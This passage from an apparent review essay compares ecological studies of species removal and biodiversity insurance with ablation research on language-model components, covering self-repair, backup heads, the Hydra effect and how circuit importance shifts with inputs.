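Comparing contexts gives better evidence. Isbell and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of helpful species as the number of shared species divided by the average length of the lists, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The scores fell in between, which by itself proves little, since errors in detecting species would make the lists differ even if the same plants mattered every year. But the overlap also shrank as contexts differed in more ways, for example in both year and function instead of year alone, and random errors would not normally cause that.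 The team then shuffled the contexts within each experiment 1,000 times and found that the real pattern of overlap would be very unlikely if the lists were unrelated to year, place, function or scenario (P < 0.001).

Isbell later joined Byrnes, Gamfeldt and colleagues (2014) in examining the method's limits. In *Investigating the relationship between biodiversity and ecosystem multifunctionality*, they applied it to five functions at a German grassland site and counted harmful effects as well as helpful ones. For a single function, about 19% of species helped and 15% did harm. Over all five functions, 54% helped at least once and 48% did harm at least once, so the rule that classes most species as valuable also classes nearly half as harmful. They left open how best to decide which species have a real effect. They recommended a different measure, which is to count how many functions in each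 plot exceed a threshold and repeat the count for every possible threshold.

Gamfeldt and Roger (2017), in *Revisiting the biodiversity-ecosystem multifunctionality relationship*, dispute the related claim that diversity becomes more important as researchers consider more functions. They found that the relationship between diversity and functioning does not change with the number of functions. This doesn't contradict the finding that different species matter in different contexts, but it undermines the inference from that finding that an ecosystem needs more species to perform more functions.

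### Bacteria, meadows and ants

Langenheder, Prosser and Solan (2012), in *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes*, tested directly whether diversity helps more when conditions fluctuate, which none of these grassland counts does. They grew all 31 possible combinations of five strains of soil bacteria for 42 hours, either at a constant 22°C or at temperatures that swung up to 4 or 8 degrees either side of it, and measured respiration. Combinations with more strains respired more, and the benefit was greater with the larger swings, as the insurance hypothesis predicts.

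But most of the benefit came from one strain, which became more active when the temperature swung widely. The activity of the other four fell or stayed the same, and combinations without the first strain did no better under fluctuation than at a constant temperature. A random set of n strains includes that one with probability n/5, so larger sets did better largely because they were more likely to contain it. Diversity still helps anyone who doesn't know which strain will do well, but the strains did not take turns as the two grasses do. Langenheder and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on the buffering effect in which diversity had stabilising, destabilising or no effects.

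Bouvier, Venail and colleagues (2012), in *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance*, studied natural bacterial communities from two lagoons in southern France, one much saltier than the other. They diluted some communities from the saltier lagoon to remove rare species. They then put the bacteria in chambers whose walls let through salt and nutrients but not cells, and moved the chambers between tanks of the two waters every 48 hours. The more diverse communities were more abundant and more productive. Their productivity was also clearly steadier, but diversity had no statistically significant overall effect on how steady their numbers were. Letting in new bacteria from outside made little difference. Because the team moved every chamber, the experiment can't show whether diversity would have helped as much in unchanging water.

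Response diversity itself is harder to test, because researchers must first measure how each species responds. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) did this for 96 plant species in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, then exposed transplanted communities to different intensities of land use. Communities with more varied responses functioned more steadily, while their mix of species changed more. That fits the hypothesis well, since steady functioning depends on some species replacing others. Pitzer and colleagues still describe the evidence for the hypothesis as scarce.

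*Functional redundancy compensates for decline of dominant ant species* (Yeeles, Lach and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian field experiment that changed conditions for other ants by removing competitors. The team destroyed colonies of three dominant species, reducing their numbers by 94 to 99%, and for a year measured four jobs that ants do. Seed dispersal increased, protection of plants from insects decreased, and scavenging and seed-eating showed no overall change. A combined measure of all four rose, mainly because more ant species were present after the dominant ones declined.

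For every job except seed dispersal, the species that had contributed least alongside the dominant ants tended to gain the most importance once those ants were gone. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, because a species with an unusually low first estimate tends to get a higher second one. Yeeles and colleagues attribute the gains to release from competition, which would make these ants similar to the Oregon whelks. There was also less spare capacity without the dominant ants. At the performance threshold where diversity mattered most, adding one more function took about 11 extra species in the undisturbed plots, but only about 8 where the dominant ants were gone. Each remaining species was contributing more, so losing another would probably do more damage.

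## How far does the comparison between species and network components hold?

Removing components from a neural network has raised some of the same difficulties as removing species from a shore. But some of the ecological findings may not apply to networks, because a trained network is a fixed set of numbers rather than a group of living populations.

### Indirect effects

A network component can matter indirectly, just as the starfish at Mukkaw Bay affected a sponge that they never ate. In the circuit that picks out "John", the S-Inhibition heads work by making the Name Mover heads attend less to the wrong name.

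*The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter language model, distinguishes a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's raw score while everything else stays constant. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

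In most layers, the total effect of removing a component was smaller than the component's direct effect, even though removal also disturbs whatever depends on it, because later components partly made up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by subtracting the total effect from the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the answer's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The ablation score then understates what the head was doing, much as removing whelks from a shore with starfish understated what whelks can do.

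### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while mapping the "John" circuit in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of all three Name Movers with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. To their surprise, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They looked for the heads that now wrote to the output, and named the eight strongest "Backup Name Movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like Name Movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the wrong name.

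A year later, the DeepMind team ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

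Both teams used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They found self-repair in every model family they tried, but it was usually incomplete. For the same head, it could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's whole contribution on another. The amount of importance that self-repair hides therefore depends on the input too.

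They traced two routes by which repair happens:

- **Normalisation.** Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. If the others add up to 4 and the divisor falls from 1 to 0.95, they now count for 4.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but treat the figure as a rough guide.
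- **Reduced erasure.** Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's score and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to react to, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

In the second case, no component has taken over the head's job. The closest ecological counterpart is a predator that eats less of a prey species when that prey becomes scarce, rather than a whelk population that expands to fill a gap. Rushing and Nanda looked for neurons that consistently repaired the effect of removing one head in Pythia-160M, but no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

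### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is a general form of reduced erasure. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team turned these neurons' signal down in steps, through neutral to fully reversed, instead of deleting them.

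Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions, and for 68 of them the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. An emergency backup would instead stay inactive until the signal failed and then switch on. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal, even in the intact model. The team calls these 52 counterweights and concludes that ablation merely releases them. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

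A straight line is good evidence that a component doesn't act as a switch, but it doesn't show what the component is for. A head that only did the name-copying that earlier heads had left undone would also respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 candidates because the weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 81 is not an estimate of the proportion in networks in general.

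Counteraction seems to be common in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse the previous layer's output in five of the seven model families they examined. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the team changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it.

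*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the eight heads in GPT-2 small as real backups. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The team also proved that measuring components one at a time in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component, the same problem that grasses B and C posed in a wet year.

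The remedy is to measure the effect of ablating each head, first with the Name Movers in place and then with them removed, and to rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This resembles testing whelks with and without starfish. The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the same backups.

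### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each route contributes to the repair. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the right name, the network recovered 0.97 units of raw score. Other heads and MLP layers supplied a net 0.51 units of this by contributing more. Another 0.32 came from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give and lowered it less after the ablation. Normalisation supplied most of the rest.

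The team then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. Ablating ten heads removes more signal from some models than from others, so they compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 units of signal from each.

| | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired | 0.55 | 0.12 |
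| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model repaired slightly more than it had lost, while the largest repaired only about a quarter, partly because it had less suppression to release. The largest model's other heads also restored less on balance, but they still responded to the damage. In a test with somewhat more damage, preventing the most responsive heads from reacting increased the loss by about 0.30. The largest model had 34 such heads, while the model with 1 billion parameters had only one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the 34 responses may cancel each other out.

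A similar trend appeared in a second model family, OPT. But these results all come from a single task with template sentences, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, so it would be risky to extend the trend to today's largest models.

Compact backups may also be less common than the "John" circuit suggests. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit for a different concept, whether something is alive, from four models and then searching again for one. The second search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

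### Fourteen times the damage?

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports the sharpest contrast between single and joint ablation. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each task had up to ten models, differing only in their random seed, the starting point for training. Ye then ranked the components by the damage from ablating each one and by the size of the gradient for its weights, which engineers often use to estimate importance because it takes little compute. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal (a correlation of 0.72) but poorly for sorting (0.27).

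Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation damage. In the sorting models, ablating such heads one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. The individual losses are small partly because Ye selected components whose ablation did little damage relative to their gradient, but this selection does not explain the joint loss.

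The loss from removing these heads together should be compared with the sum of their separate losses. Ye compares it with the average loss per head instead, and so reports joint damage 14 times greater than the individual results predict. Ye counts 35 of these heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed that many, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum.

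Models also vary greatly around this average. In one model, ablating the components one at a time reduced accuracy by 9 points each, and ablating them together reduced it by 14, which is less than the sum of the separate reductions. In another, ablating them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

Even if removing two components together really does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, that doesn't prove that components compensate for each other. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place. Under that scoring, two heads might each add to the right answer's margin of safety, so that losing either one changes few answers and losing both changes many, even if no component reacts to the loss. Gong and colleagues have stronger evidence of compensation, because performance dropped sharply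 when they removed the Name Movers and held the recovered heads at their normal outputs.

All of Ye's scores come from lists of 8 to 11 numbers, although the models had trained on lists of 3 to 7. These scores can't show whether the same heads are redundant on lists of the lengths used in training, or whether any head's importance changes with length.

### Where components are unlike species

**Ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged.** The whelks took months to become more numerous after the starfish had gone, and the kangaroo rats' effect took ten years to appear. A single ablation has no comparable delayed effect, because self-repair takes place within one forward pass and only components downstream of the ablated one can react. Slow recovery requires retraining. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) notes that ablation without retraining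 measures what a model depends on immediately, but not how much performance it could regain.

**A researcher can repeat a test on a network exactly.** Paine had to use the neighbouring shore for comparison, and no two stretches of shore are identical. A researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without an attention head, so the ablation accounts for the entire difference in output. It is also much easier to test the effect of removing several components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a computer can test them all, although nobody could test all of the roughly 10⁴³ possible combinations of heads.

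However, repeating an experiment exactly still tests only one network. Ye's joint losses ranged from 10 to 73 points among models that differed only in their seed, so a claim about a kind of network requires several training runs, just as a claim about starfish requires several shores. Ablation can also be less natural than removing a species, since some shores have no starfish but perhaps no input would make a particular head output zero. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting a network into a state that never occurs in use.

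**Abundance has no agreed counterpart.** Community importance divides a species' effect by its share of the community's weight. For a component, the divisor could be its share of the parameters, the size of its output or how often it is active, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, has a single core neuron for true-or-false judgements. Giving it the value it takes on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's margin between the two answers. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. If abundance means a share of the neurons, then

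> CI = 0.527 × 458,752 ≈ 242,000

If it means the share of these prompts on which the neuron is active, and the neuron is active on all of them, then

> CI = 0.527 × 1 ≈ 0.53

The neuron is an extreme keystone by one measure but not a keystone by the other. The comparison with species therefore holds for importance measured as total damage, but the keystone concept doesn't apply to network components until researchers agree on what to divide that damage by.

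**The analyst decides where one network component ends and another begins.** Biologists disagree about the boundaries of some species, but they can easily tell a starfish from a mussel. Networks have no such natural division. *The Hydra Effect* says that the correct unit of analysis is unclear and that whole layers are probably too coarse. A layer can contain both a head and its backup, and ablating that layer removes both, which hides the redundancy. If one layer writes something that the next layer erases, each looks important when ablated alone, but ablating both might have little effect. Ecologists also sometimes remove several species together, but they can usually identify the species they removed.

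### Does training select for insurance?

A network could have backups because training favours networks that still work when damaged. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, which switches off a random selection of activations at each training step and thereby penalises reliance on any one of them. But the DeepMind team found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

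Dropout may discourage some forms of compensation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find layers reversing each other, and they tentatively link this to dropout in those models' designs. The DeepMind team conjectured, without direct evidence, that training updates occasionally break a component by accident and so produce a "natural dropout".

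Varied training data is a more promising explanation. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical small transformers on two artificial languages with similar surface statistics. In one language, a hidden topic influenced every segment of a sequence, so the model could infer the topic from several places. The other language had no shared topic. Compensation between heads developed in the models trained with the shared topic but stayed near zero in the others. When the team ablated whole layers, the difference was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

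Similarly, in a larger experiment, a model trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure developed the Hydra effect, while one trained on simple word-sequence statistics did not. Rohweder and colleagues also offer a theorem. Under its assumptions, ablating one of two such units would not lower the average support for the right answer at all, but most experiments have found only partial repair.

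These results suggest that components learn to produce the same output from different evidence. Wang and colleagues had noted that training is unlikely to preserve perfect duplicates, but that components may look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. Rushing and Nanda later found that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small do move names on other text. Such a head is redundant on the "John" sentences, just as grass B is redundant in a wet year.

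This is insurance in the ecologists' sense. Training can select for it directly, because the inputs vary between steps and a component that helps on some of them lowers the loss. Without dropout, training is much less likely to protect a network against losing a head, because every head is present at every step.

On the rival account, redundancy is accidental. Normalisation amplifies whatever remains after an ablation as a side effect of how it works. Suppression heads may exist to stop the model from being overconfident, as Wang and colleagues speculated, in which case their weaker suppression after an ablation would also be a by-product. Changes in redundancy during training give this account some support too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in a very small Pythia model during training. Early on, ablating both did far more damage than ablating either alone. By the end,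 ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. If training selected strongly for protection against lost components, one would expect this redundancy to last and would not expect larger Pythia models to repair less. However, these are only a few cases, and a network may benefit from redundancy on one task and lose it on another.

Even if a network's ability to compensate for lost components arose by accident, the network would still resemble an ecosystem in this respect. Whelks did not evolve to protect the Oregon shore against the loss of its starfish, yet they took over part of the starfish's role. If anything, selection is more likely to produce insurance in a network than in an ecosystem, because training adjusts all of a network's components to lower one shared training loss, whereas each species evolves separately. Present evidence supports the view that training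 selects for coping with the variety of inputs in the training data. It gives little reason to expect protection against the removal of components, or against inputs unlike any in that data.

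## Does a component's importance change when the inputs change?

Many different subsets of a network's components can perform equally well on data like its training data but may perform very differently on other inputs. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) measured this difference in *The Heuristic Core* by pruning one language model twelve times.

### Twelve prunings of one model

The team trained BERT further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. A model can score well on MNLI by answering "follows" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Another collection, HANS, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" share every word, but neither implies the other.

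The team then used a pruning program to choose which heads and MLP layers to remove while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. The program replaced each removed component's output with its average over the training data, without changing the weights. The team ran it 12 times with different random seeds. Each run removed half of the components, and every component it removed was a head.

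All 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full model's 83.3% accuracy on MNLI. Their accuracy varied far more, from 4.1% to 50.2%, on HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Which subnetwork did better also depended on the type of pair. One scored 50.2% on these "if" pairs but 19.5% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%, respectively.

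The range on the "if" pairs deserves less weight because the full model got only 33.0% of them right, while guessing between "follows" and "doesn't follow" would get about 50%. RoBERTa, a similar model that handles HANS much better, gives clearer evidence. It scored 83.1% on the "if" pairs before pruning. Its 12 half-size subnetworks scored between 45.6% and 79.8% on those pairs, but between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI.

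Subnetworks left after removing 70% of BERT's components still had 74 to 76% accuracy on MNLI, but nearly all of them failed on nearly every kind of HANS pair.

### Nine heads that survived every pruning

Nine of BERT's heads were in every subnetwork, at both levels of pruning. Twelve random subnetworks of the smaller size would share about 0.00008 heads on average. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core, because most seem to compute something simple. Four attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, and some of the rest attend to the previous or next word.

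If these heads produce the shortcut, removing one might be expected to improve accuracy on HANS. The team ablated each of them from the full model, and in several cases the opposite happened:

| Head removed | MNLI | HANS, subject and object swapped | HANS, "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
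| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% |
| All three of the above | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 37.6% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Average head outside the nine | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |

Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on MNLI and by 41.3 points on the swapped pairs. If importance were measured only on MNLI, this head would rank well below head 11 in layer 8, whose removal slightly improves accuracy on HANS.

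Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this happens because the model's better judgements build on the shortcut. To detect that the doctor and the president have changed places, a model must first match each word with its repetition, then compare the words' roles. A network that only matches words has only the shortcut. Additional heads can override it, but they need the matches as input, so removing a matching head disables them too.

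The order of events during training fits this account. The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks just before the model began to improve on HANS. As it improved, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on HANS grew, which suggests that the model was adding heads to the core. On a rival account, the network starts with separate shortcut and general solutions and eventually settles on the general one. If that were so, the subnetworks would share few heads, and the smallest one would shrink once the model generalised.

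However, the team did not trace the connections between the core and the later heads, and something else could partly explain the result. The right answer is "doesn't follow" for every kind of HANS pair that the team tested on BERT's heads. An ablation that only made the model more likely to answer "follows" would therefore lower accuracy on all of them, but would hardly affect accuracy on MNLI, which has a mixture of answers.

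GPT-2 shows signs of such a tilt. The team repeated the experiment on it and included some pairs where the right answer is "follows". Removing head 9 in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the "if" pairs by 12.9 points but raised it by 3.1 points on similar pairs with "since", where the second sentence does follow. For 10 of the 12 heads that GPT-2's subnetworks shared, removing the head moved accuracy on these two kinds of pair in opposite directions. But a tilt doesn't rule out a loss of word matching, because a model that can no longer detect the swap may well fall back on "follows".

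The nine BERT heads rank differently in importance on MNLI and HANS. Ranking them by how much accuracy falls when each is removed gives a correlation of about −0.27 between MNLI and the swapped pairs, which with nine heads is indistinguishable from no relationship. The correlation between the swapped pairs and the "if" pairs is 0.95. Changing the inputs can therefore reorder the heads or leave their order almost unchanged.

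On the swapped pairs, removing the three matching heads together caused a loss of 83.1 points, more than the 75.8-point sum of their separate losses. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as further evidence that other heads rely on the core. This evidence is weak because on the "if" pairs the joint loss was 12.9 points, less than the 21.1-point sum of the separate losses.

Seven of the nine heads each changed MNLI accuracy by at most 0.4 points when removed alone. The pruning program still never removed them, even though it was designed to preserve the model's ordinary predictions. Other components can probably compensate for the loss of any one of these heads in the full network, but not after half the network has been removed. As with the whelks and the starfish, a head's importance depends on what else is present as well as on the inputs.

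BERT showed the same pattern on a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.2% to 90.2%, but accuracy on questions with misleadingly similar wording fell from 14.8% to 3.3%. Single heads had smaller effects in RoBERTa, where the largest was a drop of 19.3 points on one kind of HANS pair, with no change on MNLI. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise through a different mechanism.

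### The "John" circuit on altered sentences

The circuit that picks out "John" in GPT-2 small allows a different test, because researchers had already described what each of its heads does. By their description, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. In one set, they added a remark about the person who receives the gift, such as "John was happy", so that both names occurred twice. In a second set, they added another remark so that the recipient's name occurred three times.

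GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when both names occurred twice. The team then ran the published circuit alone, replacing everything outside it with averages, and compared the logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | New circuit for these prompts | Connections in that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same as published) | 110 |
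| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

A good circuit should behave like the full model, but on the altered prompts the published circuit outperformed the model, by a factor of 2.6 when the recipient's name occurred three times.

The ablation itself caused this odd success. In the original sentences only the giver's name is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths that carry information about that repetition but not the equivalent paths for the recipient's name. Because the ablation replaces the excluded paths with averages, the heads that detect repetitions pick up the repeated "Mary" but not the repeated "John", and the circuit reliably answers "John". The full model detects both repetitions and is less confident in its answer.

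Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for a circuit on each new set of prompts. Both searches found the original 26 heads and all the original connections. Each extra mention of the recipient added ten connections, which carry information about that mention to the heads that detect repetition. This is strong evidence of stability, but only across three closely related kinds of sentence. It also doesn't show that each head contributes as much as before. The new circuits reproduce about 77% of the full model's preference, compared with 90% for the original, so they may be missing something that matters more in longer prompts.

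### Failures within the original task

A circuit can also fail on the task researchers found it for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases, rather than the average, for the "John" circuit and two others. The "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The "docstring" circuit, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in a computer function's documentation.

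For each circuit, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from the original task and another 1,000 to supply stand-in values for everything outside the circuit. They tested all one million pairs, measuring the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They also ran a less demanding test, in which the stand-in prompt matched the test prompt as closely as in the original research. For the "John" circuit, this meant keeping the same place and gift but changing the names.

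| Circuit | Any stand-in: mean | Any stand-in: worst | Matched stand-in: mean | Matched stand-in: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit held up even in its ten worst cases with arbitrary stand-ins, where its top-ranked year was the same as the full model's. These cases were the worst because they combine a late year such as 1694, after which few answers are possible, with a stand-in prompt that allows almost any answer.

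The other two circuits failed on ordinary prompts. On a prompt in which Justin gave a kiss to somebody, the full model answered "Erica", but with some stand-ins the circuit answered "them". Results were especially bad on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when the gift is romantic. If so, those components, like the bed detector in the image network, have a small effect on average but a large effect on a few inputs. The test prompts used only eight different gifts, so the problem appeared without any shift to unfamiliar inputs.

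But the stand-in values partly caused the failures. Half of the ten worst cases for the "John" circuit used the same stand-in prompt, as did seven of the ten worst for the docstring circuit. The averages were also much lower with matched stand-ins. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the circuit can fail, but they did not identify any missing components or establish whether other components perform the task on romantic prompts.

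### Same heads, different signals

An average over many prompts can hide differences in how a model solves them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method tracks signals, where a signal is one component's output along one direction. It starts from the heads that directly raise the score of the right name. For each head, it removes signals from earlier components, the most influential first, until the head no longer attends where it did. The removed signals are the small set responsible for the head's attention, and the method then repeats the search on their sources. Because the circuits include signals, two of them can have the same heads and still differ in what passes between them.

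The team used sentences with 15 different wordings. The answer was the first of the two names in half of the sentences and the second in the rest. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to wording.

One of GPT-2's Name Mover heads was part of the circuit for both orders of names, but the signals it received were very different. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked that name as the second item of a pair, and the Name Mover attended to the mark. When the answer was the first name, that mark didn't help, and the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model generated these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

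The same mixture of stability and change appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese mostly used the same components, but many of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits tended to differ more between more distantly related languages, with a correlation of 0.88, although four languages provide only six pairs.

Ablating a whole head removes all the signals it carries, so the Name Mover would correctly score as important for both orders of names, but the score would not show that the head works differently for each order. This helps to reconcile the findings of Franco and colleagues with those of Nainani and colleagues, who found the same 26 heads each time but also noticed that an early head responds differently depending on which name comes first.

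Some changes of wording seem to have larger effects. For subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that sentence templates fall into two groups in GPT-2 small, with circuits that overlap substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits, and that it is a mistake to average over many templates to find a single circuit for the task. Such groups might also differ in other ways, such as how common their words are.

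*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a program to sort prompts into groups without telling it which task each prompt came from. In all three models tested, every group contained prompts from only one task. The program also often split one task across groups. In GPT-2, for example, it separated sentences naming two people from sentences naming three. But other variants of the same task stayed together, particularly in a task about completing sequences.

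### Stable blocks and changeable neurons

Results in larger models are also mixed, and depend heavily on the size of the components. Li and Subramani compared circuits across six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic puzzles, the "John" sentences and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used gradient scores to select the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

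| | Heads and whole MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The importance of heads and whole blocks hardly depended on the inputs. Most of the same components mattered from one example to the next, and the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Removing the circuit for science questions hurt a model's addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition did.

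This stability partly reflects the components' large size. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons. A block can be important for every task even if each task relies on different neurons inside it. Similarly, an ecologist who cleared all the plants from every meadow would find that plants mattered in all of them, but would not learn whether the same species mattered in each.

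Among the larger components, those specific to addition were the one clear exception. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed the components that belonged only to the addition circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the components that belonged to only one circuit hurt performance elsewhere about as much as on that circuit's own task, or more.

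Neurons behaved differently, with few recurring across examples of the same task. Removing the recurring neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons, except on the "John" sentences, where it made no difference. Circuits made of directions that a separate program had extracted from the model's activity were not much more consistent than circuits made of neurons. Some of the variation in neurons between examples may be noise, since each example's list came from gradient estimates for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

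In image networks, too, small components can matter for one kind of input and hardly matter for others. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) selected the feature maps in one layer of the classifier ResNet-50 that contributed most to recognising black widow spiders. Ablating 2% of the layer's feature maps greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on the other classes.

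Attention heads in a larger language model were fairly stable when the form of the prompt changed but the task stayed the same. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct examples of a task with prompts that describe the task in an instruction. It examines heads whose output, translated into words, indicates what the task is about. On average, the two kinds of prompt had 73% of these heads in common. One head produced words related to "cities" with both kinds of prompt whenever the task was to name a country's capital, and words related to "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

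Unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used a different set of heads, so changing the task affected these heads more than changing the wording did. The 73% might be lower on prompts that the model answers incorrectly, because the study selected heads using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Franco and colleagues also used only correctly answered prompts when they traced their circuits.

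### Search models on unfamiliar subjects

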